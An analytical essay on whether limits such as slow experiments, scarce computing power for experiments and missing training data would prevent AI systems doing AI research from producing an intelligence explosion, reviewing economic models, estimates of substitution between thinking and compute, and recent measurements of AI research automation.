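In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, listed five limits on a very intelligent system. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed. Some facts are missing, and more thought will not supply them. Some systems are so chaotic that no computer could predict them far ahead. Laws, habits and the need for people's consent slow things down. Finally, even a very intelligent system cannot break the laws of physics.

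Amodei still expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. By the 1/s rule, faster thinking alone could do this only if waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the time now. He relies partly on better thinking, which could find quicker experiments and ways around some of the obstacles. He also says that many drug trials are slow because the drugs barely work. A large effect takes fewer trials to detect, as with the basketball player's grip. It may also show sooner, but a large effect doesn't help when the result itself is slow to appear. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on an AI news site, says that medicines against ageing might take 60 years to test.

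The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on slow feedback. In Transformer's summary, their main example is the self-driving car. Developers improved these cars through repeated practice, much as AlphaZero improved at chess, but the process took decades instead of hours because safety limited how fast each round of practice could go.

Safety can limit how fast a system learns by trial and error. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without one before their makers could be 95% sure that they were at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 30 miles per hour would need over 11 years. Ten thousand cars would need only six weeks, but nobody should put that many on the road before knowing whether they are safe. Developers therefore have to start with a few cars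 and add more as the evidence builds up. Simulation can reveal many faults earlier, but only those the simulator can reproduce.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that a few years could pass before more AI research leads to new technology, but argues that this delay would only postpone faster progress. That is true if many projects can wait at the same time. But if ten discoveries each depend on the one before and each takes three years to test, the delays add up to 30 years.

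### Experiments that cost computing power

AI research falls between the parking program and the drug trial. Its trials run on computers, but a large one can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments.

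In a possible *software intelligence explosion*, AI systems would improve AI software, the better software would do still better research, and progress would keep accelerating even though the stock of computers grew little. Copies of an AI researcher could supply a huge amount of thinking. Whether such an explosion could happen depends partly on how much that thinking would achieve without more computing power for experiments.

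Tom Davidson, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, discusses this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He starts from a formula that economists use for two inputs that can partly replace each other, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. With equal shares for both inputs, it is

speed of progress = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

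L is the amount of thinking and K is the computing power for experiments. Both equal 1 today, so the speed of progress is also 1. Because the two inputs have equal shares, 1% more of either speeds up progress by half a percent at today's levels.

The number ρ (rho) measures how well thinking can replace experiments. If ρ is 1, thinking and experiments can replace each other completely. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with K fixed at 1 the speed of progress can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). This limit is 32 for ρ = −0.2 and 2 for ρ = −1.

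The case ρ = −1 is the same as the 1/s limit with s = ½. The formula then becomes 1/(½ + ½/L), as if the researchers spent half their time thinking and half waiting, and no amount of thinking could replace an experiment. When ρ is closer to zero, thinking can replace more of the experiments. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes.

| ρ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited thinking |
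|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

ρ makes fairly little difference with ten times the thinking, but determines almost all of the outcome with a million times. Even these ceilings may be too high for the later stages, because ideas usually get harder to find. If each improvement takes more experiments than the last and computing power stays fixed, progress will reach a maximum speed and then slow down.

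### Estimates of ρ

According to Davidson, economists have estimated ρ in other industries at between about −1.2 and −0.15, which gives maximum speed-ups of roughly 2 to 100 times. The research organisation Epoch AI used a figure for American factories, equivalent to a ρ of −0.4, to argue against a long explosion.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used companies' purchases to try to estimate how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other in AI research. If computing power becomes cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company that can easily substitute one for the other will buy much more computing power per researcher, while a company that needs them in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix. Their data covered 27 company-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

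Their results are given in terms of σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, thinking can replace experiments well enough that there is no ceiling. Using total computing power for research, they got a σ of 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.61. They got a σ of about zero when they instead counted experiments close in size to the company's largest models, which would mean that extra thinking brings no extra progress unless the number of large experiments also grows.

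The two results differ because computing power became much cheaper, but the largest models grew faster than the price fell. The companies bought far more computing power per employee as it became cheaper, which makes it look like a good replacement for people. But a single experiment at the largest size became more expensive compared with a researcher's pay, and the companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as if they couldn't do without those experiments.

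The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research used a third as much computing power as training at every company in every year, which amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They warn that the second result could be badly wrong for that reason. The first result depends on how they calculated the price of computing. When they calculated it differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, and a value below 1 implies a limit on progress.

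### Objections to the formula

Davidson thinks limited computing power is the best objection to a software explosion, but he does not trust values of ρ from studies of other industries. Those studies typically cover cases where the ratio of workers to equipment varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would multiply the amount of thinking by thousands or millions. They also measure short-term effects. If a factory suddenly gets twice as many workers, they get in each other's way at first, but over the years its managers reorganise the work to use them, which fast AI researchers might do with their own work in weeks.

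The studies measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Davidson mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and the median answer was six times. Cleverer researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. Davidson therefore finds a maximum speed-up of less than 10 times implausible and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. On this view, limited computing power would not stop an explosion early on but could do so later. He gave a 10–40% chance that software alone could achieve the equivalent of 100,000 times more training computation within a year.

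These are guesses about hypothetical researchers, as Davidson more or less admits, and eight people's opinions are weak evidence. A commenter on his post offered a better argument. Over 13 years, the computing power available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold, while the number of researchers grew perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times. If the two were poor substitutes for each other, one of them should have become nearly useless, yet companies still want more of both. Another reader replied that the price of computing power fell enormously over the same period, so we should expect the mix of computing power and researchers to change anyway.

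Davidson accepted the commenter's argument against the simple formula but thought it much weaker against the version that counts only large experiments. The number of large experiments has not grown much, since each one uses far more computing power than it used to. His own reply to that version is that large experiments can't be essential, because AI software has kept improving over the past decade even though their number has probably fallen.

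The main dispute is therefore whether small experiments can replace large ones, and some evidence suggests they can't do so completely. Cunningham and colleagues describe research by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that better training methods reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 2.5 each year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Some methods evidently help only in large models, so researchers who test them on small ones may wrongly reject them. If computing power stopped growing, companies might also have no way to use such methods. Davidson wrote in 2026 that this could very plausibly block a software explosion.

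An experiment could give more direct evidence on some of this than company accounts can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and measuring what each team achieves. This would be expensive, so they also propose using AI systems in place of some people. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be opinions, but choosing between researchers and computing power is part of their job.

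### The dispute over data

An AI researcher could also run out of experience to learn from. Language models train on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, and if they needed millions of examples for every new job, collecting those examples could take decades. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson accepts that today's methods have this limitation, but he expects AI to replace them.

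He imagines that AI systems first become very good at AI research, which they can practise inside a data centre. They then discover a learning algorithm that needs no more data than a person does. Learning a new job would then take about as much experience as a person needs, which companies could collect quickly. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the recordings would contain over 300 years of work for each job.

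Davidson expects two kinds of delay. First, companies currently improve their training data largely by drawing on human experts. Once AI systems are better than the experts, the systems will have to produce better examples themselves. The second delay, which he calls the "paradigm tax", occurs when an AI system invents a new method. Models understand today's methods partly because people have written millions of pages and programs about them. Nothing like that exists for a new method, so the next model may understand it poorly.

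He argues that both problems would slow every step by about the same proportion, so the steps would still get shorter. If successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, a 50% delay would stretch them to 18, 9 and 4.5 months. He would be surprised if missing data more than doubled the length of the explosion. But his argument depends on the proportion staying the same. If the delays grew from 50% to 200% and then 500%, each advance would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate.

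Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, had given Transformer a more pessimistic view a few months earlier. He said AI research consists of many skills that people learn from experience, such as designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies nobody has done. Reed thinks that even if every employee at the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, collecting the data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. Such problems could make an explosion take several years longer.

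Reed's argument is stronger for chip factories than for software. A software explosion does not require new chips, and an AI company's researchers do most of their work on computers, where programs can record it. As Forethought's essay points out, the company also has direct access to the real task. If a model chooses experiments badly, its developers can run the experiments and train it on the results. But collecting some of the missing data would take a lot of computing power, because finding out whether somebody has good judgement about large training runs requires large training runs.

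Davidson's argument depends on AI finding a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's. Human learning shows that such an algorithm can exist, but not that anyone can find it soon. Davidson says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language model training has improved over time. He lists several other routes, such as better learning within a session and practice on artificial data. EfficientZero V2, which learned many Atari games from two hours of real play, shows that some progress is possible, at least in small environments with clear scores.

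The algorithm would also have to work outside the data centre. Davidson says learning algorithms carry over to new subjects much better than trained networks do. AlphaZero's algorithm mastered both chess and Go, and the transformer, the kind of network behind language models, also works for pictures and sound. The transformer is the better example, because chess and Go both have complete rules and a clear winner. In StarCraft, where a player can see only part of the map, AlphaStar made almost no progress when it practised without recordings of human games.

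Davidson's most striking example is the human brain, which evolved for hunting but is also good at physics. But the brain evolved by dealing with the physical world and took up abstract subjects later, while an algorithm developed in a data centre would have to move from abstract subjects to physical tasks. Companies could reduce the risk that it fails at those tasks by testing it on a few real ones early, as Davidson recommends.

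Even if it works, an efficient learner still needs some experience, and some kinds take a long time to produce. The recordings from 1,000 people would contain 300 years of work but no result that took longer than four months to appear. A system could learn from them how managers run meetings, but not whether a decision made in the first week ruined the company three years later. To learn that, it would have to use older records or wait. Davidson's timetable is therefore most convincing for jobs in which people quickly find out whether they did well.

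### AI systems doing AI research

AI systems have so far done best at research tasks that provide a quick score. Anthropic reports that one of its models made a training program run about 52 times as fast. The model could change the program, time it and try again. But the company also reported no sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. These results are compatible because, by the 1/s rule, even if AI did half of all research work instantly, research overall would go only twice as fast.

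Speeding up programs can also run into limits. If a program already uses half of what a chip can do, for example, it can be made at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the work until another part limits further progress. They also think AI could get much better at tasks whose results are easy to check without improving as much at those whose results are hard to check.

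Skills that are harder to measure have improved more slowly. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models.

A small study outside the AI companies suggests that judgement is still a weakness. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't show how often this happens, and authors may be especially critical when somebody else answers their question. Still, the agents' engineering skill, which programming tests can train, wasn't enough to produce everything the authors wanted.

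Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI carries out. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the company divided its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the time staff spend on them, and used its own models to rate how automated each was. Anthropic said that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If Claude did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast.

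Employees' estimates of their own speed are higher. Staff at Anthropic said that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put the figure at 1.4 to 2 times. Such estimates can be wrong. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but nobody has shown that people have become better at judging their own speed.

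### Whether the gains could sustain themselves

For an explosion to happen, AI has to speed up research enough that each improvement takes less time than the last. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the speedup this requires, measuring ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of AI software have both roughly tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that doubling the effort eventually doubles the efficiency. Doubling the efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For this to continue without more people or computers, those 4.5 points must double the research effort again, so each point must add about 15%.

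Cunningham and colleagues compared this with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on programmers' speed. Even if Anthropic's staff are right that they now work four times as fast, their speed has risen by only about 9% per point. Doubling effort would then lead to a further increase of about 48% instead of 100%, and each round would add less than the one before. To reach the threshold, the staff would have to be working almost 12 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think even the factor of four is too high, but they also expect the gain per point to rise as models take over more of the work.

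The threshold is uncertain too. They assume that software efficiency triples each year, but the estimates they list for language models range from a 1.5-fold to a tenfold increase. If efficiency grew tenfold while research effort tripled, each point would have to add only about 7%, and the staff's estimate would meet the threshold.

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that this calculation combines. One is an increase in the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the other is an increase in how much of that work it can do on a given computer. If only the second improves, the tasks that still need people slow the research as a whole, as in the 1/s limit. If only the share of tasks grows, the same computers must handle more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

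In Tadepalli's model, each kind of progress needs a return above 1, meaning that doubling the total research effort more than doubles the gain. The estimate for the share of tasks is 3.45, based on the lengths of tasks that AI systems can complete in METR's tests. The estimate for efficiency is only 1.07, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain numbers at random 200,000 times, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

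The rate at which AI systems become cheaper to run at a given level of ability accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the simulation. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements could change the simulation's result considerably. They would not settle the dispute over ρ, because Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that AI researchers need for thinking but not for experiments.
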